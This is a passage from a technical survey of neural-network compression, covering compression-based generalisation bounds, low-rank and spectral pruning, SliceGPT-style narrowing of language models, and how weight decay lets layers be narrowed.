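| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers appear highly compressible, while layers 4 and 6 would need more parameters than they already have. But the estimates leave out the constants, the logarithms, the factor L² and the ratio of output length to margin. For 19 layers, L² is 361, and including it alone would raise the estimate for layer 12 to 8.2 million parameters, more than three times the number of weights in the layer.

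Even without these factors, the bound is vacuous. Layers 9, 12, 15 and 18 together need about 91,000 parameters, and with eight bits per parameter, the counting theorem becomes vacuous for CIFAR-10 at about 18,000 parameters.

The bound still improves greatly on earlier norm-based ones. The closest of those, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, is about 10¹⁵ on the same network, far above the bound from counting the network's weights. Arora and colleagues omitted depth and logarithmic factors from all the norm-based bounds, so they consider comparisons among these fair, but they concede that the omission puts parameter counting at some disadvantage.

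They also tested whether the bound follows the actual generalisation error. After about 120 passes through the training data, the training error was almost zero, but the test error kept falling. The bound kept falling too, though by less.

They also trained two copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training labels perfectly, but the first classified 77.22% of held-out pictures correctly and the second only 9.86%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and less activation contraction, both of which lower the bound on its error. This is evidence that these properties are related to generalisation, although it comes from a single pair of networks.

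### Choosing the rank reduction from data

Replacing a weight matrix with one of low rank makes a network faster, unlike random projection, because multiplying by two thin matrices takes fewer operations. Truncating the singular values of the weights is often a poor way to find the low-rank matrix, because it ignores which inputs the layer receives.

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix doubles the first input coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Typical inputs have size 0.1 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Truncating the matrix to rank one keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, which gives a typical error of 1. Dropping the first instead gives a typical error of 0.2. Data-driven methods find the better choice by minimising the error in the layer's outputs on a sample of inputs.

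Zhang and Saab (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, prove what this approach can recover. They assume the trained layer is a noisy version of an unobserved layer whose weight matrix has rank k. On the sample inputs, each output of the trained layer differs from that of the unobserved layer by independent random noise of variance σ², plus a small misfit. The method chooses the rank-k matrix whose outputs are closest to those of the trained layer. A formula based on singular values gives this matrix directly.

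For n sample inputs and a layer with d inputs and d′ outputs, the mean squared difference between the recovered and hidden layers is at most of order

σ² × k(d + d′)/(nd′),

plus a term for the misfit. The fraction is roughly the number of parameters in a rank-k matrix divided by the number of observed outputs. With k = 50, 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 50,000 samples, it is 0.002, so the fit removes almost all the noise.

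A second theorem requires only that the hidden layer's outputs have approximately low rank. This assumption is more realistic because the outputs of trained layers often have lower effective rank than the weights. But the fraction is then √(k(n + d′)/(nd′)), or 0.23 in the same example. A third theorem gives nearly the same rate when the method uses only the outputs after the ReLU. Zhang and Saab acknowledge that this theorem does not explain why methods that account for the ReLU tend to work better in practice.

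All three theorems bound the recovered layer's distance from the hidden layer, not from the original one. The recovered layer differs from the original by the noise that the method removed, so the mean squared difference between the two stays near σ² however many samples there are. The compressed network is therefore close to the original only if σ² is small. The theorems also treat one layer at a time, so they do not bound the error at the network's output.

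### Generalisation bounds that count the rank

Ledent and colleagues use low rank to bound the generalisation gap of the original network. For a network with L layers of width h and weight matrices of rank k, they prove a sample complexity of order hkL², compared with h²L² from counting all parameters. With h = 1,024 and k = 100, the first is about a tenth of the second.

Trained weight matrices usually have many singular values that are small but not zero. The proof therefore splits each matrix into two parts at a threshold. The part with the large singular values has low rank, and the proof bounds it by counting parameters. The part with the small singular values has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based bound is enough. Because this proof keeps the small singular values, it doesn't have to allow for the error that the truncation proof introduces by discarding them.

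The balance between the two parts depends on a number p between 0 and 2, which we can choose separately for each layer after training. At p = 0, the bound depends on the exact rank. A larger p gives less weight to small singular values, but the product of spectral norms then enters with the power 2p/(p + 2). If BΠS is 1,024 and p is 0.5 in every layer, this factor is 1,024^0.4 = 16. The parameter count in the truncation proof contains the square of the same product, which is about a million. However, the smaller factor comes with a higher power of the width, 1.2 instead of 1.

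For convolutional layers, the bound counts each filter once. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 2,359,296 weights, and each input patch has 4,608 entries. If the layer's weight matrix has rank 50, it contributes to the bound like a layer with (512 + 4,608) × 50 = 256,000 weights.

An earlier bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio also uses the rank, but it contains a constant raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues estimate that this constant is at least 11, which gives a factor of about 26 billion for ten layers. Their own bound avoids this factor, but they report that it is still vacuous for large networks unless the bound is aggressively optimised. It also requires the weight matrices to have low rank, whereas most of the evidence for low rank in trained networks concerns the neurons' outputs.

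Jacot, Choi and Wen (2025), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, use low rank to get a bound that doesn't depend on the network's width. They split each matrix between two hidden layers into two thin factors. The result, which they call an accordion network, is a chain of shallow networks, each with one wide hidden layer, joined by linear layers that are only as wide as the rank.

For each shallow network, they use the F1-norm. This is the smallest possible sum of incoming length times outgoing length over the neurons of any shallow network, however wide, that computes the same function. The complexity of the whole chain is

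(product of Lipschitz constants) × Σ (F1-norm/Lipschitz constant) × √(input dimension + output dimension),

where Σ adds up the terms for all the shallow networks. Each dimension is the rank of a matrix, except at the two ends of the chain. If the training loss is small, the bound on the mean squared error on new data is proportional to this complexity divided by √m.

The F1-norm also helps determine when low rank can lead to a narrower network. Each shallow network can be rewritten, possibly with more neurons, so that its sum of lengths is close to its F1-norm. Randomly sampling neurons from this version gives a hidden layer whose width depends on the F1-norm and the permitted error, not on the original width. The errors can grow through the rest of the chain, by at most a factor equal to the product of the later Lipschitz constants.

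These Lipschitz constants can be much smaller than the corresponding products of spectral norms. A zigzag function with slopes of 1 and −1 has Lipschitz constant 1 however many turns it makes, but each turn needs another neuron, and the F1-norm grows with the number of turns. But exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, so in practice one often has to use the product of spectral norms instead. The bound also requires the ranks to be exactly limited, so Jacot and colleagues do not claim that it always improves on Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's. In their experiments, their bound was about ten million times too large, but it fell at about the same rate as the test error when the number of training examples grew.

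## Choosing neurons from the correlations of their activations

Zhang and Saab use a sample of inputs to choose a low-rank matrix, but they keep every neuron. We can also use such a sample to find neurons to remove. If a neuron's output on the data is nearly a weighted sum of the outputs of other neurons in its layer, we can delete it and adjust the others' outgoing weights to compensate. In *Spectral Pruning*, Suzuki, Abe and colleagues (2018) build a compression method on this idea and prove a generalisation bound for the compressed network.

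For example, suppose a layer has three ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and outgoing weights 1, 1 and 4. No two of the incoming weight vectors are multiples of each other. But if both coordinates of every training input are positive, the (½, ½) neuron always outputs the average of the other two. Deleting it and raising the other outgoing weights from 1 to 3 then leaves the network's output unchanged on the training inputs. On the input (2, −2), however, the output rises from 2 to 6.

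### The degrees of freedom of a layer

Let φ be the list of a layer's h activations for some input. Each entry of the covariance matrix C is the product of two neurons' outputs, averaged over the training inputs. (Suzuki and colleagues don't subtract the means first.) The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and each eigenvalue is the mean square of φ's component along its direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is zero on every training input, so at least one neuron's output is exactly a weighted sum of the others' outputs on those inputs.

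The degrees of freedom at level λ are

N(λ) = μ₁/(μ₁ + λ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + λ) + … + μ_h/(μ_h + λ),

where μ₁, …, μ_h are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to λ adds ½, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. N(λ) is thus a smooth count of the directions that matter at level λ, and it rises as λ falls. It describes the activations and not the weights. A weight matrix of full rank can still produce activations with few degrees of freedom if the inputs vary mostly in a few directions.

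### Selecting neurons and refitting the next layer

Let J be the set of neurons to keep and φ_J their activations. The method predicts all h activations from the kept ones by means of a matrix A, which minimises

mean squared length of (φ − Aφ_J) + a penalty on the size of A.

The solution is the reconstruction matrix A = C_FJ (C_JJ + T)⁻¹, where C_JJ holds the covariances among the kept neurons, C_FJ holds those between all neurons and the kept ones, and the diagonal matrix T sets the penalty. The next layer's weight matrix W becomes WA, which applies W to the whole layer as reconstructed from the kept neurons. In the example above, with a negligible penalty, A has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), which turns the outgoing weights (1, 1, 4) into (3, 3).

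The minimum of the expression above is the input loss of the set J. It weights every neuron in the layer equally, even one that the next layer hardly uses. The output loss measures how well the kept neurons reproduce Wφ, the sums that the next layer receives. Spectral pruning looks for the set of a given size that minimises θ times the input loss plus 1 − θ times the output loss, for some θ between 0 and 1.

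Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method adds neurons greedily, as Ye and colleagues do, but with this loss in place of the training loss. The objective is not submodular in general, although Suzuki and colleagues describe it that way to justify the greedy search. Submodular means that a neuron helps less the more others are already in the set. Suppose that on two training inputs neuron a outputs 1 and 0, neuron b outputs 1 and 0.1, and neuron c outputs 0 and 10. Neither a nor b alone predicts much of c, but 100(b − a) equals c exactly. The penalty discourages such large weights, but the usual guarantee for greedy search does not follow automatically.

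### The width condition

The theorem on the compressed width comes from drawing neurons at random. A neuron's leverage score is its share of N(λ), given by its diagonal entry in C(C + λI)⁻¹ divided by N(λ). Active neurons that the others cannot predict have high scores. Suppose we draw k neurons with probabilities equal to their scores. A result by Francis Bach then implies that if

k ≥ 5N(λ) ln(16N(λ)/δ),

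the drawn neurons can, with probability at least 1 − δ, reproduce every weighted sum of the activations with a mean squared error of at most 4λ, as long as the weights in the sum have length at most 1. Suzuki and colleagues set δ to 1/5, which turns the condition into k ≥ 5N(λ) ln(80N(λ)).

Applying this to each neuron in turn bounds the input loss by 4λN(λ). Some draw achieves this bound, so the best set of k neurons does too. The theorem does not directly cover the greedy search, but its proof uses only an upper limit on the loss and a condition that keeps neurons with very low leverage scores out of the set. We can check both after a greedy search.

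The table shows what the condition requires in a very wide layer with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The last column gives the number of principal directions (the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues) that would be enough for the same error.

| λ | N(λ) | Guaranteed width | Guaranteed squared error, 4λN(λ) | Principal directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 540 | 0.61 | 2 |
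| 0.001 | 49 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 157 | 7,400 | 0.063 | 16 |

Most of the guaranteed width comes from the factor 5 ln(80N), which is 36 in the top row and 47 in the bottom one. Part of this factor is due to random drawing, which can pick the same neuron more than once. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated and equally active neurons, it takes about 519 draws on average to pick each of them at least once, while choosing them directly takes 100. The 4 in the error bound also loosens the guarantee. An error of 0.61 is more than a third of the activations' total mean squared length of 1.64, while keeping two principal directions would leave an error of only 0.40. If the neurons are uncorrelated, those two directions are two of the neurons.

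A layer of 1,000 neurons meets the condition with fewer than 1,000 draws only if N(λ) is at most about 26.

### From one layer to the output

The theorem for the whole network assumes that the network has one output and that its activation function, like the ReLU, has Lipschitz constant 1 and the scaling property. It also assumes that in a layer of h neurons, each neuron's incoming weights have length at most R/√h, so the layer's weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most R.

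Suzuki and colleagues analyse two ways of compressing the layers. The backward procedure starts at the last hidden layer and works towards the first, so at each earlier layer it has to preserve only the inputs of the neurons already kept in the next one. The simultaneous procedure treats all layers independently, so it has to preserve the inputs of every neuron in the next layer. The theorem for this second procedure also assumes that neurons with low leverage scores have small incoming weights. They call this assumption rather strong, but note that it holds when the neurons in a layer have similar variances, which batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, helps to ensure.

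For a network with L matrices, the backward procedure with θ = 0 gives

root-mean-square error on the training inputs ≤ Σ (2.58R)^(L−ℓ+1) √λ_ℓ,

where the sum runs over ℓ from 2 to L and λ_ℓ is the smallest level at which the hidden layer feeding matrix ℓ meets the width condition. The constant is √(20/3), from the proof. The paper says that θ = 1 keeps the extra factors in its general formula at or below 1, but the formula itself gives this at θ = 0, where only the output loss counts.

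With four matrices, R = 1 and λ = 0.0001 in every hidden layer, the bound is 0.26. Suzuki and colleagues assume that R is about 1, which is a severe limit. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with the usual random initialisation has a Frobenius norm of about 32, so each layer would multiply the error by up to 82.

The refitted weights can exceed the original limits. When two kept neurons are nearly identical, like a and b above, the reconstruction matrix can have very large entries, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The neurons can be rescaled, without changing the function, so that each compressed matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most 2.58R, but the limit on each neuron's incoming weights no longer holds. Over ten matrices, the limit on the product of the Frobenius norms rises by a factor of about 13,000. Spectral pruning is therefore less suitable as a first step towards a norm-based bound than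 Maurey's sampling, which never increases that product for a layer.

### Balancing compression error against estimation error

The generalisation theorem adds the cost of choosing the compressed weights from m training examples. It assumes inputs of limited length and a loss function with a limited Lipschitz constant. Up to constants and logarithms,

true loss of the compressed network ≤ training loss of the original network + Σ √λ_ℓ + √(Σ k_ℓ k_(ℓ+1) / m),

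where k_ℓ and k_(ℓ+1) are the numbers of inputs and outputs of matrix ℓ after compression. The sum of the √λ_ℓ is the compression error, which falls as the compressed layers get wider. The last term is the estimation error. It grows with the number of weights in the compressed network and doesn't depend on the original width.

The best width makes the compression and estimation errors about equal. If the eigenvalues are again 1/j² and a single matrix connects two hidden layers of compressed width k, then, ignoring constants, k neurons are enough for λ = 1/k². The compression error is then 1/k and the estimation error is k/√m. With m = 50,000 examples, both are about 0.067 at k = 15. At k = 60, the compression error falls to 0.017, but the estimation error rises to 0.27. The smallest total error shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), as Golowich and colleagues' depth-free bound does. If the eigenvalues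 fall like 1/j⁴, it shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples instead of sixteen.

If k has to satisfy the full width condition, the best choice is about 76 neurons and the total is 0.81, even without the other constants. The matrix applied to the input adds further error, because pruning hidden neurons does not shorten the input. With 15 neurons and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, that matrix alone gives an estimation error of 0.96.

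The bound holds for all choices of compressed widths at once, so we can choose the widths after seeing the eigenvalues. For three original layers of 1,000 neurons, this freedom adds only about 0.02 to the bound, again ignoring constants. The theorem covers only the compressed network, but Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura later extended the approach to the original one.

### Tests on image classifiers

Suzuki and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 300, 1,000 and 300 neurons on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. In the last hidden layer, the eigenvalues fell much faster for MNIST. When they pruned only that layer, the relative error was about 100 times smaller for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts.

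They also compared their measure of size with that of Arora and colleagues on VGG-19. For each layer, they multiplied together the degrees of freedom on its two sides and the number of positions in a filter. This gives 4,583 parameters for layer 12, about a fifth of Arora and colleagues' figure, and 270,216 for layer 6, about a thirteenth. For layer 9, Arora and colleagues' figure is smaller. Both sets of estimates leave out constants and logarithms. The estimate for layer 12 corresponds to about 23 degrees of freedom on each side, for which the width condition would require about 850 channels, more than the layer's 512.

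On ImageNet, spectral pruning reduced ResNet-50 from 25.56 to 12.38 million parameters and from 7.75 to 3.45 billion operations per image. After ten more passes through the training data, the smaller network was 72.99% accurate, compared with 72.89% for the original. A network of the same size produced by ThiNet, an earlier pruning method, was 71.01% accurate.

In a separate test, further training recovered most of the accuracy lost to compression. Removing 19% of the parameters from a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 75.21% to 66.12%, and retraining raised it to 74.04%. These tests used the simultaneous procedure with θ = 0.5. ResNet also has shortcuts that skip layers, which the theorem does not cover.

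### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and reuses the same hidden layer at each step, so a small pruning error can build up. In *Spectral Pruning for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Furuya, Suetake and colleagues (2021) average the covariance matrix over both the steps and the training sequences. Their bound on the true loss is the training loss plus terms of order √λ and k^(5/4)/√m. The constant factors in these terms can grow rapidly with the length of the sequence.

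They reduced a hidden layer from 128 neurons to 42 in a network that reads MNIST digits pixel by pixel. The table gives the smaller network's accuracy before any retraining.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 128 neurons | 96.80% |
| Spectral pruning to 42 neurons | 92.61% |
| The same 42 neurons without refitted weights | 83.60% |
| 42 random neurons with refitted weights | 34.72% |
| 42 random neurons without refitted weights | 23.13% |
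| 42 neurons trained from scratch | 93.35% |

Both the selection and the refitting help. Retraining the pruned network raised its accuracy to 97.08%, above the original's. This was a favourable case, though, because only about 50 of the 128 neurons ever produced a nonzero output on the training data, so the rest could be removed without loss.

A language-modelling test was harder. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 100 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words. Pruning the network from 128 neurons to 42 raised its perplexity from 114.7 to 207.6, and retraining lowered it to 124.3. A network trained from scratch with 42 neurons had a perplexity of 145.9, or 132.5 after the same further training. Furuya and colleagues set the penalty to zero in both tests, although their theory relies on it to keep the weights small.

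### Rotating before deleting

The principal directions in the earlier table need far fewer dimensions than the guaranteed number of neurons. Spectral pruning can't use them directly, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change its result. In a transformer, however, the vector that passes from block to block can be rotated safely. Each block adds its output to this vector, whose number of entries is called the embedding dimension or hidden size. Before the next block uses the vector, a normalisation step divides it by its length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so rotating the vector before this step and rotating it back afterwards has no effect.

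In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this fact to narrow language models. They run sample texts through the model, compute the covariance matrix of the vector at each block and take its eigenvectors as the new axes. They multiply the neighbouring weight matrices by the rotation to these axes, which leaves the model's function unchanged. Then they delete the axes with the smallest eigenvalues, which removes rows from the matrices that read the vector and columns from those that write to it.

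Suppose the vector has two coordinates and takes the values (3, 3.1) and (−2, −1.9). Deleting either coordinate would lose about half of the squared length. If we rotate the axes to lie along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the values become (4.31, 0.07) and (−2.76, 0.07), and deleting the second coordinate loses almost nothing. Without rotation, deleting only a few of the columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands.

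Different blocks need different rotations, so SliceGPT adds a matrix between blocks to convert from one set of axes to the next. *MoDeGPT* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that these matrices can increase the parameter count by up to 10%.

Ashkboos and colleagues prove that the rotation doesn't change the model's output. Deleting the directions with the smallest eigenvalues also minimises the squared error, on the sample texts, of reducing a single vector to a given number of dimensions. But they give no bound on the error of the whole model after deletions in every block, and no generalisation bound.

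Deleting dimensions harmed some models more than others. Deleting 25% of them raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT-66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2-70B. With 30% deleted and some light retraining, Llama-2-70B averaged 74.3% on five question-answering and reasoning tests, compared with 76.6% for the original.

Newer models can be harder to narrow. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, measured the following perplexities for SliceGPT without retraining.

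| Model | Original | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 35% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 7.50 | 10.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 13.73 | 27.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 19.13 | 29.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 21.53 | 26.38 |

At 25%, perplexity rises by 37% for Llama-2-7B but more than doubles for Llama-3.1-8B. Moriello and colleagues keep all the rotated axes in one stored model, so users can choose the width when they run it. They also refit one matrix in each block by penalised least squares, much as spectral pruning does. At 35%, this lowers perplexity from 29.20 to 24.78 for Llama-3.2-1B but raises it slightly to 29.05 for Llama-3.1-8B.

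### Narrowing the feedforward layers of language models

A transformer also has ordinary hidden layers inside its feedforward blocks, and these are often much wider than the vector between blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these layers has 14,336 neurons, while the vector has 4,096 entries. Lin and colleagues narrow these layers by almost the same method as spectral pruning, keeping the neurons with the highest leverage scores and refitting the next matrix by least squares. *FLAT-LLM* (2025) uses the same method but cuts the computing time from hours to minutes.

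When MoDeGPT compressed the whole of Llama-2-7B by 30%, including its attention blocks, perplexity rose from 5.12 to 7.51. In the same test, SliceGPT raised it to 10.47. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 60.8% with MoDeGPT and to 53.7% with SliceGPT. The larger Llama-2-70B lost less accuracy, falling from 70.0% to 66.8% over eleven tasks.

Lin and colleagues do prove an error bound for each feedforward block. On the sample texts, the total squared error is at most

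S² × (1/μ_min) × (εh / (k(1 − ε)))² × (sum of the squared eigenvalues beyond the k-th),

where S is the spectral norm of the block's second matrix, μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and ε is at least the sum of the removed neurons' scores. The scores here are shares of N(λ) before division by N(λ), so each lies between 0 and 1, and ε must be below 1. Removing a quarter of 14,336 neurons would therefore require their scores to average less than 0.0003. The factor 1/μ_min causes another problem. If one neuron is an exact combination of others, μ_min is zero and the formula breaks down, although deleting that neuron would cost nothing.

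This bound covers one block at a time. The theorems of Suzuki and colleagues don't give a bound for a whole Llama model, because they assume a plain feedforward network. Llama models have attention and multiply pairs of signals inside their feedforward blocks.

Feedforward layers seem to tolerate more narrowing than the vector passed between blocks, whose width is the hidden size. *SPAR* (2026) prunes a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Keeping only 10% of the feedforward neurons reduced the model's language component from 2.34 to 0.82 billion parameters and lowered its success rate from 96.80% to 96.45%. With the feedforward layers at that size, shrinking the hidden size from 90% to 10% of the original lowered success from 95.90% to 84.55%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.45%. These small losses may be due as much to the tasks as to the model, since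 a narrow set of robot tasks needs only part of what a language model can do.

Removing neurons also does less immediate damage than removing whole layers. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, was tested after pruning without any retraining. It kept 90.87% of its performance when 15% of it was pruned by width, and 72.22% when the pruning removed layers.

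With enough retraining, it matters less that a narrow model was cut from a wide one. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Llama-3.1-8B's shape on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They cut its hidden size from 4,096 to 3,072 and its feedforward layers from 14,336 neurons to 9,216, keeping the most active ones, and retrained it on 50 billion more tokens. The narrowed model averaged 66.3% accuracy on eight tests. A model of the same narrow shape reached 59.9% when trained from scratch on those 50 billion tokens, but 67.5% when trained on all 250 billion.

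The outcome depends on what the pruning removes. Another method, FLAP, kept the hidden size at 4,096 and removed feedforward neurons and attention heads instead. Its pruned model reached 66.5%, higher than the 65.1% reached by a model of the same shape trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens.

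## How training itself leaves layers that can be narrowed

Every method described so far needs the trained network to have a certain property, such as a small sum of |a_j||b_j| for sampling or strongly correlated activations for spectral pruning. Random networks often lack these properties, so training has to produce them. Theorists have studied weight decay and the noise of stochastic gradient descent as possible causes.

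### Weight decay as a penalty on whole neurons

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the training loss. This sum equals the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the weight matrices. In a network with one hidden layer, hidden neuron j contributes (λ/2)(|a_j|² + |b_j|²), where a_j is the vector of its incoming weights and b_j is the vector of its outgoing weights.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron to balance these two lengths, as in Maurey's sampling, lowers the penalty without changing the function. For example, rescaling lengths of 1 and 4 to 2 and 2 reduces the sum of their squares from 17 to 8. The penalty is always smallest when the lengths are equal, and the neuron then adds λ|a_j||b_j| to it. A network that minimises the loss plus weight decay therefore has balanced neurons and a total penalty of λS, where S is the sum of |a_j||b_j| that also limits the error of random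 sampling. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to every ReLU layer of a deep network in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*.

A penalty on S favours using few neurons. Suppose a network must output 1 on each of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three neurons are available, with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. Outgoing weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71 fit both examples, and so does a weight of 1.41 on the third neuron alone. S is 1.71 with three neurons and 1.41 with one, so weight decay favours the single neuron. A penalty on only the squares of the outgoing weights would favour using all three, because those squares add up to 1 with three neurons and 2 with one.

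But weight decay does not force a layer to be narrow, because every narrow minimiser has wider equivalents with the same function and penalty. We can construct one by splitting a neuron into two copies and dividing all their weights by √2.

### Several outputs and the multi-task lasso

With several outputs, b_j is a vector. If we rescale every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, the penalty becomes λ times the sum of the lengths |b_j|. Statisticians call this penalty the multi-task lasso. It tends to keep or remove a neuron for all outputs together.

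Suppose two neurons have almost the same incoming weights, but one feeds only the first output, with outgoing weights b = (1, 0), and the other only the second, with b = (0, 1). Their combined penalty is 2λ, while a single shared neuron with b = (1, 1) has a penalty of 1.41λ. Shenouda and colleagues prove that sharing lowers the total objective whenever the incoming weights are close enough.

They also trained networks of 150 neurons on 50 examples whose labels came from a random network of five neurons with three outputs. After two million steps, weight decay left five active neurons. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights left 85, and training without a penalty left 130.

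Their theory penalises the function itself through its variation norm, which is the lowest S of any network that computes it (the F1-norm from the accordion networks). The functions with a finite norm form a variation space, which includes limits of ever wider networks. With N training examples and D outputs, some network with at most N² or ND neurons, whichever is smaller, minimises the loss plus λ times the norm over this whole space, so widening a network beyond that cannot lower the minimum.

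### A width limit from the ranks of the representations

The limit can be much lower when the data representations have few dimensions. Let Φ hold the layer's activations, with one row per neuron and one column per training example. Let Ψ hold the sums that the next layer receives from them. Shenouda and colleagues prove that if a network minimises the loss plus weight decay, any of its ReLU layers can be narrowed to at most

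(rank of Φ) × (rank of Ψ)

neurons without changing Ψ or the penalty.

The proof, in outline, uses a version of Carathéodory's theorem. Each neuron contributes a matrix to Ψ, its outgoing vector times its row of activations. After a projection that lengthens no outgoing vector, these contributions all lie in a space whose dimension is the product of the two ranks. If there are more neurons than dimensions, some weighted sum of the contributions is zero, with weights c_j not all zero. Multiplying each outgoing vector by 1 + tc_j then leaves Ψ unchanged for any t. The sum of the vectors' lengths changes at a constant rate as t moves, so it doesn't rise in at least one direction. Moving t that way until a factor reaches zero removes a neuron, and we can repeat this until the number of neurons is within the limit.

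The compression procedure keeps the incoming weights and searches for the outgoing vectors that reproduce Ψ with the smallest sum of lengths. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum. The procedure then deletes neurons whose outgoing vector is zero and rebalances the rest. In tests on CIFAR-10, Shenouda and colleagues allowed a small error in Ψ and treated tiny singular values as zero when computing the ranks.

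| Layer | Original width | Limit from the ranks | Width after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last hidden layer | 512 | 100 | 99 |
| AlexNet, last hidden layer | 4,096 | 560 | 555 |
| AlexNet, second to last | 4,096 | 3,864 | 2,369 |
| AlexNet, third to last | 9,216 | 15,525 | 8,208 |

Accuracy hardly changed. It went from 93.91% to 93.90% for VGG-19 and from 72.17% to 72.13% for AlexNet with all three layers compressed. The last hidden layers shrank most, partly because ten classes limit the rank of Ψ to ten.

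AlexNet did not meet the theorem's main condition. Compressing its last hidden layer lowered the sum of squared weights from 1,142 to 961 and also slightly lowered the training loss. That would be impossible if training had reached a minimum of the objective, so the procedure can help even when training stops short of a minimum.

### Cutting any ReLU network to N² neurons per layer

Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, extend the reduction to any ReLU network, whether or not it minimises an objective. Given any N training inputs, they construct a network of the same depth with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer. The new network gives exactly the same outputs on those inputs, and its total squared Frobenius norm is no larger than the original's.

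They narrow one hidden layer at a time:

1. Delete neurons with no outgoing weights, and move the constant output of neurons with no incoming weights into the next layer's biases.
2. Rescale each remaining neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1.
3. Solve the multi-task lasso for the outgoing vectors. Some solution uses at most (rank of Φ) × (rank of Ψ) neurons, and neither rank can exceed N.
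4. Rebalance the surviving neurons.

The next layer receives the same sums as before on every training input, so all later activations stay the same. The squared Frobenius norms of the two matrices next to the narrowed layer now add up to twice the new S. Before the step they added up to at least twice the old S, and the lasso cannot increase S, so their total has not increased.

The theorem limits the total over all layers, but the Frobenius norm of a single matrix can rise. For example, rebalancing a neuron from lengths 1 and 4 to 2 and 2 increases its contribution to the first matrix's squared norm from 1 to 4. The product of the two Frobenius norms, however, cannot rise, because it was at least the old S and now equals the new S, which is no larger. Bounds that depend on this product are therefore no worse for the narrow network, as with Maurey's sampling. This guarantee covers only the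 weights, since Ongie and Parhi leave biases out of the cost and the construction can enlarge them.

Spectral norms can also rise. In the three-neuron example, balancing and then switching to the single neuron lowers the squared Frobenius norm of each matrix from 1.71 to 1.41 but raises the spectral norm of the first matrix from 1.10 to 1.19.

### How large N² is, and what happens on other inputs

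CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N² is 2.5 billion. A layer of 1,000 neurons is wider than N² only if there are at most 31 training examples. Using the ranks lowers the limit, but with ten classes it can still be 500,000 for the last hidden layer.

If norms didn't matter, N neurons would be enough to reproduce Ψ. Each row of Φ has N entries, so at most N rows are linearly independent, and we could keep only the neurons with those rows and refit the next matrix. Keeping the cost from rising can take many more neurons. Jacot, Hongler and Golikov (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, had earlier proved a limit of N(N + 1) neurons for local minima of the loss with weight decay. They also found a local minimum that needs N²/4 neurons, so no general limit can grow more slowly than N². They observed that far fewer than N² neurons were enough in more typical problems.

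Two networks that agree exactly on the training inputs can still differ substantially on other inputs. In the example, the three-neuron network outputs 0.5 on the input (1, −1), while the single neuron outputs 0. In general, both networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most ΠF, the product of the Frobenius norms of the original network's weight matrices. Their outputs at x can therefore differ by at most 2ΠF times the distance from x to the nearest training input. If ΠF = 10, this bound allows a difference of 1 at a distance of 0.05.

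The theorem also does not lead to a useful counting bound. A ReLU layer with N neurons can fit any labels on N distinct inputs, so a network with N² neurons per layer has more than enough capacity to memorise the training set.

### Whether training finds the narrow solutions

These results show that narrow solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* and study how weight decay moves individual neurons. They trained 200 ReLU neurons on four examples with one input coordinate, labelled by a function that two neurons can compute. By pass 447 the network fitted the data, but its neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. The neurons then shrank until about pass 16,000. By pass 80,000 they had formed tight groups, and the learned function was close to the target.

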